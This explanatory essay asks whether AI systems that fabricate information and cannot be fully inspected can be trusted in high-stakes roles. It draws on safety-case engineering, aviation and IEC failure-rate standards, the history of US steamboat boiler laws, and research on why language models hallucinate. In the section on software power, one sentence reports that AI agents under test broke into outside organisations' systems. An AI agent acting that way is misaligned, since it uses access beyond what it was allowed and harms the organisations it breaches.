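# Can AI systems that fabricate information and cannot be fully inspected be trusted in high-stakes roles?

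## What has to be shown before a dangerous machine is trusted?

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers developed it for machines that can kill, such as steam boilers, railways, aircraft and nuclear reactors. The question of whether a system is safe enough now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because AI systems have begun to take on high-stakes roles, in which a single error can cause death, serious injury, loss of liberty or large irreversible damage. Software that learns from examples already helps doctors read medical scans and police match faces. Such systems are hard to assure because they sometimes present falsehoods as fact, and nobody can tell what they will do next by inspecting their internal workings.

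### Language models, agents and fabrication

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the string and starts again. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers set by training rather than written by a programmer. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. This process repeats over an enormous amount of text.

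Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that that text is a largely indiscriminate sample of the Web, much of it false or noxious, and that a model trained only on it is as likely to produce bad results as good ones. Makers therefore train the model further. People rate candidate answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights towards the answers that the raters prefer. In a newer variant, another AI system rates the answers against a written list of principles. The resulting model can draft a letter or write code, and it is called a general-purpose model because its maker sells it for many uses without fixing any of them in advance. The most capable ones are called frontier models.

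An agent is a model that can use software tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. A surrounding program reads a command in the model's output, carries it out and feeds the result back to the model as new text. An agent's mistake can therefore do harm directly, for example by deleting a database or making a payment, while a chatbot's mistake does harm only when somebody acts on it.

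A fabrication is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers usually call this a "hallucination". Suppose a lawyer asks for precedents on a tenant's right to withhold rent. The model may answer with the names of two parties, a court, a year and a page reference, all in correct form, for a judgment that no court ever gave. The lawyer can't tell it from a genuine citation by its wording, because the model produces both by predicting what text is likely to come next.

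### Two kinds of trust

A person who asks a friend to post a letter relies on what the security writer Bruce Schneier calls interpersonal trust, which comes from knowing the friend and from the friend's being human and probably from a similar background. Dropping the letter into a postbox instead requires social trust, which depends on the postal service's rules and management and the law behind them. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this distinction to AI. In their opinion, users are exposed to risk when fluent conversation invites them to trust a chatbot as they would a friend, because nobody can predict on technical grounds when its protective training will work. They would allow only the trust that a well-engineered technology earns. They treat the rules behind social trust as a contract and any breach of it as a hazard, so whether a system deserves trust becomes an engineering question with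 the contract as its requirements.

Trust in this sense is reliance that evidence justifies for a stated role under stated conditions. People trust a lift to carry eight passengers but not twenty, without forming any view of its character.

### The vocabulary of failure

A hazard is a condition of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. For an autopilot that holds an airliner at a set altitude, one hazard is "uncommanded pitch down", in which the nose drops although nobody asked for it. The crew is more likely to recover from this high above the ground than shortly after take-off. Risk is usually calculated as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so engineers who cannot make a crash less severe must make it rarer.

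A fault is a defect in the system, such as a corroded sensor contact or a plus sign in the code where a minus belongs. It may have no effect for years. A failure occurs when the system does not do what it should, such as when an autopilot drops the nose or stops holding altitude. Between the fault and the failure there is often a wrong value inside the machine, such as an altitude reading that is 300 metres too high. A good design catches many of these wrong values before they cause failures.

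Contacts corrode in one aircraft at a time, and engineers can collect statistics on how often. The wrong sign is a systematic fault, a fault of design or production that is present in every copy, so every aircraft of the type will drop its nose in the same circumstances. A second autopilot running the same code gives no protection. When supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of airliners, treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent. Copies of a language model all have the same weights, so its faults are systematic almost by definition.

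The operating envelope is the set of stated conditions under which a safety claim applies. An airliner's flight manual defines its envelope. Makers must show that equipment works properly throughout the normal envelope, as modified by any emergency procedures, and in the weather the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet, including turbulence, lightning and precipitation.

### Eight steps from an idea to a safety claim

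Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases and wrote about AI assurance more than 35 years ago, though they call themselves outsiders to AI development. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) reduces the engineering of critical systems to eight steps.

1. Environment. Engineers describe the world in which the system will work. For an autopilot this means the aeroplane and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors with the ways in which they fail and how often, and the trained pilots.
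2. System requirements. They state what the system should bring about in that world, and leave open how. In altitude-hold mode, for instance, it must keep the aeroplane within a certain range of the chosen altitude.
3. Hazard analysis. Analysts search for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm. One established method, HAZOP, works through guidewords: what might happen if this output is late, or wrong, or absent? For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest in their longer report, the list may need additions such as "is a lie".
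4. Safety requirements. These limit how often each dangerous failure may occur, and call for defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that no single fault can bring down an aircraft.
5. Requirements validation. Engineers check that the safety requirements really eliminate or reduce every hazard. Remedies bring hazards of their own. A fire-suppression system in the electronics bay can fail too, and the analysts then have to go back and consider that. The first five steps repeat until the list stops growing.
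6. System specification. Only now do the designers write down how the system will work. If they come across a new danger on the way, it goes back to step 5.
7. Implementation and verification. Builders make the system, and verifiers establish that both the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. They review code, analyse it with tools, test it, and sometimes prove properties of it mathematically. The more critical the system, the more independent of the builders they have to be.
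8. Assurance case. Someone assembles the claims, the evidence and the argument that connects them into a document that others can attack, and an authority uses it to decide whether the system may operate. When the claim concerns safety, the usual name is a safety case.

The last step must include separate judgments of how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that estimate. An engineer might be 95% confident that a system will have fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, and so expect to be wrong about one such claim in twenty.

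Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry's verification methods are fairly elementary, mostly code review, analysis tools and testing. After a disaster, the press and the public tend to complain that the machine wasn't tested enough, which is a complaint about step 7. Bloomfield and Rushby instead trace all modern aircraft failures to step 5, and through it to the four earlier steps and the organisations that carried them out. They do not support this sweeping claim with a survey of accidents, but their chief example fits it well.

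The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In Bloomfield and Rushby's reading, nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single angle sensor. More testing of the code against its specification would not have helped, because the omission was in the requirements the specification had to meet. The principle that no single failure may cause a catastrophe was already decades old, but engineers can apply it only to failures they have recognised as potentially catastrophic. The FAA grounded the fleet until 2020, and its 2024 guidance implements a requirement in a 2020 act of Congress that manufacturers document failure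 modes and pilots' response times more clearly.

### How rare a failure has to be

Step 4 needs numbers. In American civil aviation the permitted probability falls as the effect grows worse. The guidance sets these ranges for large aeroplanes:

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Term | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |
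| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

A "failure condition" is the effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, whatever combination of failures and errors caused it. The limit of about one in a billion flight hours applies to each catastrophic condition separately. The rules also require that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe.

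The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. By the FAA's account, the British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so the regulator assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

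The verbal standard behind the number is that the condition should never be expected to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes. The number matches the verbal standard only loosely. At the lower end the fleet flies 1.5 × 10⁸ hours, so a single condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.15 times on average, and a hundred such conditions would produce an average of 15 catastrophes. The FAA accordingly denies that its values are accident-rate goals or expectations. A maker who calculates 10⁻⁹ has still not complied if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The regulator has kept the old figures because aircraft designed with them, and with the no-single-failure rule, have proved acceptably safe in service. The figures are part of a design method, and applying them to AI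 without that method would not provide the same safety.

Nobody could confirm such a rate just by running the machine and counting failures, since a billion hours is about 115,000 years. Confidence has to come largely from understanding how the machine works.

IEC 61508 is the common reference outside aviation. It is an international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, such as the trip that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure rises too far. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a trip that acts no more than once a year (low-demand mode), the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts more often, or all the time, the measure is dangerous failures per hour.

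| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The related standard for machinery uses the same hourly bands for SIL 1 to 3, according to *IEC 62061*, a summary page by Pilz, which makes safety equipment. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) likewise gives 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest failure rate that anyone may claim. For low-demand systems, its guidance allows claims down to 10⁻⁶, ten times lower than the table's floor of 10⁻⁵, but it was written when parts of the standard were still drafts. The same guidance assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, or perhaps one time in a hundred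 with exceptional care in training and alarm design, which is SIL 1 at best.

The hourly rates in the machinery standard cover random hardware failures, such as corroded contacts. For software, IEC 61508 prescribes working methods that become more demanding with each integrity level, on the theory that careful work leaves fewer systematic faults. A program's integrity level therefore largely describes how people made it. The current edition dates from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next, and DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry from the Albanian standards body, shows the new software part at the formal approval stage in June 2026.

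### Certifying a product, a firm or a person

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product, a firm or a person meets a stated standard. A product certificate covers the product in a particular use. The FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that hazards lie in the environment, so nobody can say whether software is safe until they know what it is attached to. Similarly, British guidance says that even when a component has a safety integrity level (SIL) certificate, the plant's designer must still confirm that the complete safety function reaches its required level. A product certificate also applies to only one version of the product. Most sectors require new tests and re-certification after a change, according to the US National Academies'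 committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and models that their makers keep updating will strain those rules.

Certifying a firm's process is different from certifying its product. An auditor who certifies a company under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, confirms that the company follows suitable procedures and keeps records of them. Good procedures make good products more likely, but a company can follow every procedure and still build the wrong thing, so the procedures do not establish that any one product is safe.

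Examiners test a sample of what a person can do and infer the rest. A pilot's licence rests on some hours of examination and a record of training. Examiners infer from these how the pilot will perform on thousands of later flights, relying on long experience of how people who pass such tests go on to behave. A language model that passes a medical examination has answered the same questions as human candidates, but the experience used to interpret a pass comes from those humans. Treating the model's pass as a licence would therefore still rely on the kind of trust we place in people.

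The law may require certification or leave it to voluntary standards. Regulators also get involved at different times, the FAA usually early in a safety system's development and the US road-safety regulator more often near the end. The National Academies committee wants makers of systems with machine-learned components to demonstrate adequate safety before broad use, instead of relying on investigations after accidents.

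### Where AI breaks the sequence

AI creates problems at two places in the eight steps, which Bloomfield and Rushby attribute to different causes. Learning disrupts steps 6 and 7. The engineer of a conventional autopilot can point to the code that holds altitude and argue that it will do so in every circumstance within the envelope. A learned component has no such code because its behaviour emerged from training examples, and its makers lack a detailed account of how it works that anyone could verify it against. This is true even of a narrow system, such as a camera system that recognises runways. But its makers know what it is for, so they can still describe the environment, list the hazards and write safety requirements in the usual way.

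Steps 1 to 5 are hard to carry out for general-purpose models, which Bloomfield and Rushby call foundation models. The maker of such a model does not know whether a customer will use it to draft hospital discharge letters or to operate a valve. Without a definite environment to describe, the maker cannot draw up a definite list of hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the developers of each application must carry out these steps, and they ask which general claims about a model would be most useful to those developers. In the meantime, they want makers and governments to work through representative applications in detail, including everyday ones, whereas current commitments concentrate on the worst imaginable cases.

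A hospital that builds on such a model can do the first five steps for its own wards, perhaps better than the model's maker could. Steps 6 and 7 require knowing how the model arrives at its outputs, which the maker cannot tell the hospital.

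## Should AI systems meet the standard set for other hazardous machines?

A hospital that cannot learn how a model works might still use it on the strength of a good trial and careful staff. Whether it may do so depends on what the operator of a dangerous machine owes to the people it could hurt. The argument for treating AI like boilers, aircraft and reactors has three premises and a conclusion:

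1. Whoever wants to use a machine that can do great harm must first show that it is safe enough for that use.
2. The more harm the machine could do, the stronger the proof has to be.
3. Some AI systems, in some uses, can now do great harm.
4. Therefore, whoever wants to use those systems must first supply proof as strong as society demands for other machines that could do as much harm.

The conclusion specifies how strong the proof must be but not how to obtain it. Aviation already follows the first two premises, since the worse a failure's effects, the lower the probability it permits. Most of the dispute is over the third premise and whether AI is similar enough to other machines for the conclusion to follow.

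### What power means for software

Unlike a boiler, which can kill with its own stored energy, a model produces text that is harmless until a person or a machine acts on it. Its power therefore depends first on its reach into other systems. "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", a 1992 essay by the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson that IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) reprinted, gives an early example. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out the standard hardware interlocks and relied on software to do the same checks. Leveson counts seven accidents with massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal, before the company added hardware safety devices. The program was dangerous because it controlled the radiation beam. An AI agent gains reach in the same way, through every account, tool and valve that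 somebody connects to it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems.

Speed matters because people can stop only what they notice in time. Leveson recounts that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the computer printed alarms hours late while the operators had minutes to decide. A supervisor who reads one command while an AI agent issues a hundred is in much the same position, even if every log works.

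The number of copies in use matters too. Suppose a model recommends a fatal dose once in a million consultations. A doctor with the same error rate who saw 30 patients a day for 35 years would most likely retire without ever making that error. A model that handled two million consultations a day would make it twice a day on average, and each hospital would see too few cases to recognise a pattern.

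A model that drafts birthday cards on a disconnected laptop has none of this power, and the third premise doesn't apply to it.

### The steamboat laws

James Watt ran his steam engines at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch and opposed higher pressures because he thought they were too likely to cause explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run, and owners put them into steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097.

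Engineers fitted safety valves, and lead plugs that would melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. According to Leveson, this was because the engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler and had designed for conscientious operators, while real crews had little training and earned more by overriding the safety devices.

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed some 60 people. The federal government then paid the Franklin Institute to find out why boilers burst, in what historians consider its first grant for scientific research. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how the Institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. It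 also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

The U.S. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. The inspector could have no stake in making boilers, but the owner paid the fee. The law set no test, so the inspector only had to give an opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use". Otherwise, Congress relied on punishment. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and in a lawsuit the explosion counted as evidence of negligence until the owner showed otherwise.

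Explosions continued. In eight months before August 1852, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven of them killed more than 700 people. Congress then replaced the system of inspection:

| | Law of 1838 | Law of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid the inspector | The owner, $5 a visit | The government |
| Test of the boiler | None specified | Water pressure at 1.5 times the working pressure for high-pressure boilers, before first use and every year |
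| Engineers | Owners had to hire "experienced and skilful" ones | Inspectors examined them and licensed them for a year at a time |
| Explosion as evidence of negligence | Yes | No; owners had asked Congress to drop this |

Under the U.S. steamboat act of August 1852, inspectors tested a boiler with water at 165 psi before allowing it to operate at 110 psi. They could put one safety valve beyond the crew's control. Anyone who deliberately weighed down a valve risked 18 months in prison. Licensed engineers had to point out defects to the inspectors and report serious accidents, or lose their licences.

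Langlois and colleagues tested whether the laws worked, using yearly figures for explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. The 1838 law had no measurable effect, but the 1852 law did. The rate in 1853 was 0.0022, compared with 0.0095 projected from the earlier trend. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with an actual rate of 0.0022 and a projected rate of 0.0037. These estimates are rough, because they come from a first draft with only eight years of data after the law, and better pumps and water gauges were spreading at about the same time. The law also did not prevent the worst boiler disaster, the explosion of the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* in 1865, which killed over 1,800 people.

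The same figures suggest that Congress deserves only part of the credit for safer boilers. The explosion rate had already fallen tenfold between 1825 and 1852, as boilermakers and crews improved their work by trial and error. Langlois and colleagues suspect that the government's research did more for safety than its rules. So the history supports the first premise only in part. Requiring proof of safety before use helped once boilers faced a test they could fail and an inspector whose income did not depend on the owner's fees. Learning from accidents also helped, but passengers died in those accidents, and the method works only if accidents are small enough for an industry to survive a great many of them.

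### Insurers, engineers and a laboratory

The 1852 law covered passenger steamboats. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* (1869) complained that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, many of them run by men unfit for the work. Insurers inspected some of these. In 1866, the founders of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now HSB, began selling insurance and inspection together. Owners who wanted the insurance had to admit the inspector, and the company had good reason to inspect properly because it would have to pay for an explosion. By HSB's own account, its standards soon became the specifications for boilers generally.

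But owners did not have to insure their boilers. Typical boiler pressures rose from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890, and more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after 1880, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). No state had a legal code for boilers in the nineteenth century, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States that year and 14 in Britain, which had begun to enforce high standards some decades earlier. Leveson gives those totals without the number of boilers in each country, but so wide a gap is hard to explain by the number of boilers alone.

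Massachusetts made a set of boiler rules law in 1908, according to Design World, a trade magazine. In 1911 ASME's president, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a general code. Volunteers from manufacturers, users and government agencies wrote it for ASME, and the 114-page first edition came out in 1915, more than sixty years after the steamboat law.

Electricity had testers sooner. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the wiring of the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, where many of the installations were new and unproven. The next year he opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), with $350 of equipment and money from fire insurers. He first tested an asbestos insulating paper that its maker claimed would not burn, according to the encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. UL (2019)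 quotes his motto, "know by test and state the facts", in a company history.

James and Chase Malackowski compared AI to the electricity of Merrill's day in The Korea Times in July 2026, after Illinois passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. They argued that a manufacturer's assurance about its own product is not evidence. They run a company that sells AI assurance and would profit from such audits, but the principle is sound regardless. The comparison is weaker on method, because Merrill could put a flame to the paper, while nobody has an equally decisive test of whether a model will fabricate.

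### Leveson's warning and the National Academies' proposal

Leveson was writing about conventional software, which programmers write line by line, not frontier models with billions of weights. Even so, she saw engineers building more than they could check. A Canadian utility had licensed a computerised shutdown system for a nuclear plant with about 6,000 lines of deliberately simple code, short enough for its engineers to analyse as well as test. The system proposed for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines, which she thought was too long for sophisticated verification. It also combined control with emergency shutdown, which nuclear engineers had always kept separate.

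Leveson preferred making computers safer to keeping them out of dangerous work. Her example was Elihu Thomson, who thought high-voltage electricity too dangerous but set about designing safety devices for it. Watt had campaigned against high-pressure steam and Thomas Edison against high voltage, but both only delayed the technology they opposed. Leveson was also wary of official standards, because they often prescribe methods that nobody has shown to work, manufacturers may dominate the drafting, and a company that has complied may feel no duty to do more.

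The National Academies committee applied the first premise to machine learning in 2025, when it called for makers to demonstrate safety before broad use. It says current practice is often the reverse, with fast-moving developers putting systems into use and people presuming that they work until failures show otherwise. In lower-risk sectors, demonstrations and testimonials commonly pass for evidence. The committee suggests borrowing from medical research, where a review board must approve an experiment on human subjects before it starts and review it again as it changes. It also observes that AI for reading medical scans usually advises a doctor who remains responsible for the patient. Safety-critical engineering generally requires more than this, because safety must be assured before deployment without relying on a person to step in.

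### "A model alone is neither safe nor dangerous"

This objection follows from Bloomfield and Rushby's point that hazards lie in the environment. It is correct, and it narrows the conclusion. Similarly, a certificate under the steamboat law covered one vessel running between named ports, with a stated maximum boiler pressure. The third premise should likewise be about an AI system in a particular role, and the main burden of proof falls on whoever puts the system in that role.

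The model's maker is still responsible. The 1852 act also made ironworks stamp every boiler plate with their name and the quality of the iron, before anyone knew which boat the plate would end up in. A false stamp could mean two years in prison. Boiler builders relied on these stamps, and a model's customers need something similar from its maker. It is much less clear what the maker should certify, because a model has no single property that carries over from one role to the next, as the measurable strength of iron does from boat to boat. A company that sells the public a ready-made agent with tools attached has less of an excuse, because it chose to offer the agent for use in every setting.

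### "Boilers obey known physics"

Engineers can calculate the stress in a boiler plate, but no comparable calculation can predict what a language model will write. If assurance requires that kind of knowledge, it is impossible for AI.

Congress began to regulate boilers before scientists understood how steam forms in them, which by Leveson's account was well after the middle of the nineteenth century. Inspectors in 1852 still had a useful test. A boiler that holds at 165 psi will also hold at 110 psi or any other lower pressure, at least until it corrodes, which is one reason to repeat the test every year. A language model, however, may solve a hard problem and then get an easy one wrong, so its success on test questions is weaker evidence of how it will do on other questions.

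People can control a system without fully understanding it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that operators can keep a reactor core safe by watching a few flows, temperatures and pressures, much as a vet judges an animal's health from its temperature, breathing and heart rate. The operators don't need a detailed model of the core, but they do need to know which measurements show that it is close to becoming unsafe. A maximum dose might serve as a safety limit for an AI system that proposes insulin doses, but it is hard to think of any comparable measurement for one that advises defendants on whether to plead guilty.

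The objection is therefore a good reason not to use AI in some roles, but it doesn't weaken the demand for proof. The first premise says that a machine's user must show it to be safe enough or not use it, and not using it is always possible. Some safety engineers already read their standards this way. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), Peter Ladkin tells colleagues on a mailing list that nobody he knows who is working on the next edition of IEC 61508 can see how a deep neural network could meet its software requirements. He thinks code written by a language model would fail too, partly because the standard calls for more than 50 kinds of documentation. His verdict shows that the technology doesn't fit rules written for conventional programming, not that every network is unsafe. Many of the same engineers are drafting a separate document on how to enclose a network within a critical system.

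### "People make things up too"

Witnesses misremember, experts bluff, and nobody can inspect a surgeon's brain to predict what the surgeon will do next. People still fill high-stakes roles everywhere, so asking more of a machine can look like prejudice.

Society does ask a lot of people, though. Steamboat inspectors looked into an engineer's character, habits, knowledge and experience, gave him a licence for one year, and could revoke it for negligence. Their judgment was easier because he was much like every engineer they had met before. People are also usually careful because they can lose money or liberty, but a model has nothing to lose, so liability has to fall on a company. The steamboat record suggests that liability alone is not enough. Few victims sued under the 1838 law, partly because many owners had no money to pay them. Liability is more promising for large AI companies, which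 do have money, but it still comes after the injury.

Engineers also know a lot about the mistakes people make. Leveson describes an operator who has to check a screen and press Enter to confirm it. After many screens without an error, the operator gets into the habit of pressing the key several times in a row. At a British chemical plant, a power failure made the computer print a long list of alarms. The operator stood watching the printer and wondering what to do, although the designers had assumed he would shut the plant down at once. Designers who know of such cases can plan for them. People also rescue machines more often than accident reports suggest. In a US Air Force study of 681 in-flight emergencies, crews recovered from equipment and maintenance faults 659 times, and pilots made errors in ten cases. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, and what experience there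 is quickly goes out of date as new models replace old ones.

The biggest difference between human experts and AI models is how their errors combine. Suppose two doctors each miss one tumour in twenty. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same tumour about once in 400, so a second opinion is worth having. Two copies of a model with the same error rate will tend to miss the same tumours, so the second copy will catch almost none of those the first missed.

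Human errors are not fully independent either. Aircraft makers have had separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote, on the theory that different people make different mistakes. Leveson cites a series of experiments that cast doubt on this theory. A person and a machine working together can also be less independent than they look. When a major airline gave its mechanics an expert system, they began to rely on its decisions and the quality of maintenance fell. Quality rose again after the airline changed the software to give only information, and only when a mechanic asked for it. Still, people are more independent of one another than copies of one model, which are hardly independent at all.

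The objection is partly right. Where a person does the job now, that person's record is the natural standard for an AI system. British guidance assumes that a plant operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, and it would be strange to require software doing the same task to fail only once in a billion hours. That failure rate is acceptable in an operator because the plant has other layers of protection that do not fail when the operator does. An AI system with the same failure rate could replace the operator if its errors were as easy to notice and as unrelated to failures in the other layers. Otherwise it has to be better than the operator, and how much better depends on how many plants would be exposed to the same mistakes.

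### "Delay also kills"

In 1824 a boiler explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people. A bill in Congress called for an inquiry into outlawing high-pressure boilers, but it did not pass. According to Langlois and colleagues, if a ban had followed, some passengers would have travelled by stagecoach, which was probably much more dangerous than a steamboat. They also doubt that high-pressure boilers were worse than low-pressure ones, since low-pressure boilers had caused more injuries up to the early 1830s. A safety rule can cause deaths by pushing people towards a more dangerous alternative, and newspapers seldom report these deaths.

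In a milder example, Britain regulated electricity strictly, with insulation standards that some thought higher than necessary. Leveson reports that critics blamed the rules for the country's slow electrical development. British engineers replied that faster progress in America had led to more accidents. The objection to strict rules for AI is that if driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, as their operators report, each extra month of testing leads to more deaths.

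Strict rules do not always stop an industry from growing. Passengers travelled 1,420 million miles on western steamboats in 1852, the year Congress passed a strict steamboat safety law, and 1,946 million in 1860. Traffic had grown faster before the law, but it is impossible to tell from these totals whether the law or something else slowed the growth.

Weighing the harm of delay also requires evidence about safety. Suppose that a medical AI would save 1,000 lives a year if it works as its makers hope, but would cause 3,000 extra deaths a year if it has a hidden fault. Starting at once would be expected to save lives in the first year only if the chance of such a fault is below one in four. Estimating that chance requires at least part of the assurance work that people who raise this objection want to skip.

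Because delaying a useful system can cause harm, "safe enough" in the first premise should be defined by comparison with whatever people would use instead. A regulator who compares a new system with perfection will sometimes cause deaths by delaying it. The harm from delay is also a reason to favour small supervised trials, which produce evidence while few people are exposed.

The objection defeats the argument outright when patients are dying for want of any treatment and an error could harm only those who would otherwise die, because waiting for strong proof then protects nobody. Waiting can be justified for an agent with access to a power grid, because one accident could do more harm than years of earlier use would do good.

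## Why do AI systems fabricate, and how far has it been reduced?

Engineers can estimate the chance of a fault more easily when they know how it arises. Researchers now have a fairly good explanation for fabrication, the most familiar fault of language models.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that such errors arise in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. Some survive post-training, the later adjustment towards better answers, because the usual tests give higher marks for guessing than for declining to answer.

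### Writing is at least as hard as judging

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. Kalai and colleagues compare its task of writing statements with the seemingly easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Half of the statements to be sorted are true ones from the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A base model can do this because it gives every possible statement a probability. It can accept any statement whose probability is above a threshold and reject the rest.

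If the model sorts badly, it must also write badly. The bound is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where:

- err is the probability that a statement written by the base model is an error;
- err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid");
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors, and the sorting threshold is a probability of 1/|E|;
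- δ measures a mismatch. Take all the statements above the threshold. They make up some share of the training text and some share of the model's own output, and δ is the difference between these two shares.

Falsehoods and training text each make up half of the pile, so 2·err_iiv equals the share of falsehoods that the model accepts plus the share of training text that it rejects. Suppose it accepts a tenth of all falsehoods. Each has a probability above the threshold 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. Now suppose it also rejects a tenth of the training text. Then, apart from the mismatch δ, another tenth of its output is at or below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be false, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one in this group has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

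For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percent. A model with no information about the date will misclassify half the examples when sorting valid responses from false ones. If δ is zero, the bound implies that more than 99% of its answers will be false, as expected from picking dates at random.

The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. When δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by some common factor would make the model fit its training text better, and pretraining optimizes that fit. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time, but the model was less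 well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no falsehoods. Real training text contains many, so they expect real error rates to be higher.

### Facts that appear only once

A model that has learned to add can give the sum of two numbers it never saw together, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound, which depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should fabricate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

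The 20% is a share of all birthday facts, and the model need not get the ones it saw only once wrong. Those facts matter because they indicate how many others the training text has missed. This way of estimating what is missing goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, then roughly a fifth of the next sightings will probably be of new species. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, and large models seldom get it wrong. When a person's birthday appears only once, in an obituary, it suggests that there are other people whose obituaries the model never saw.

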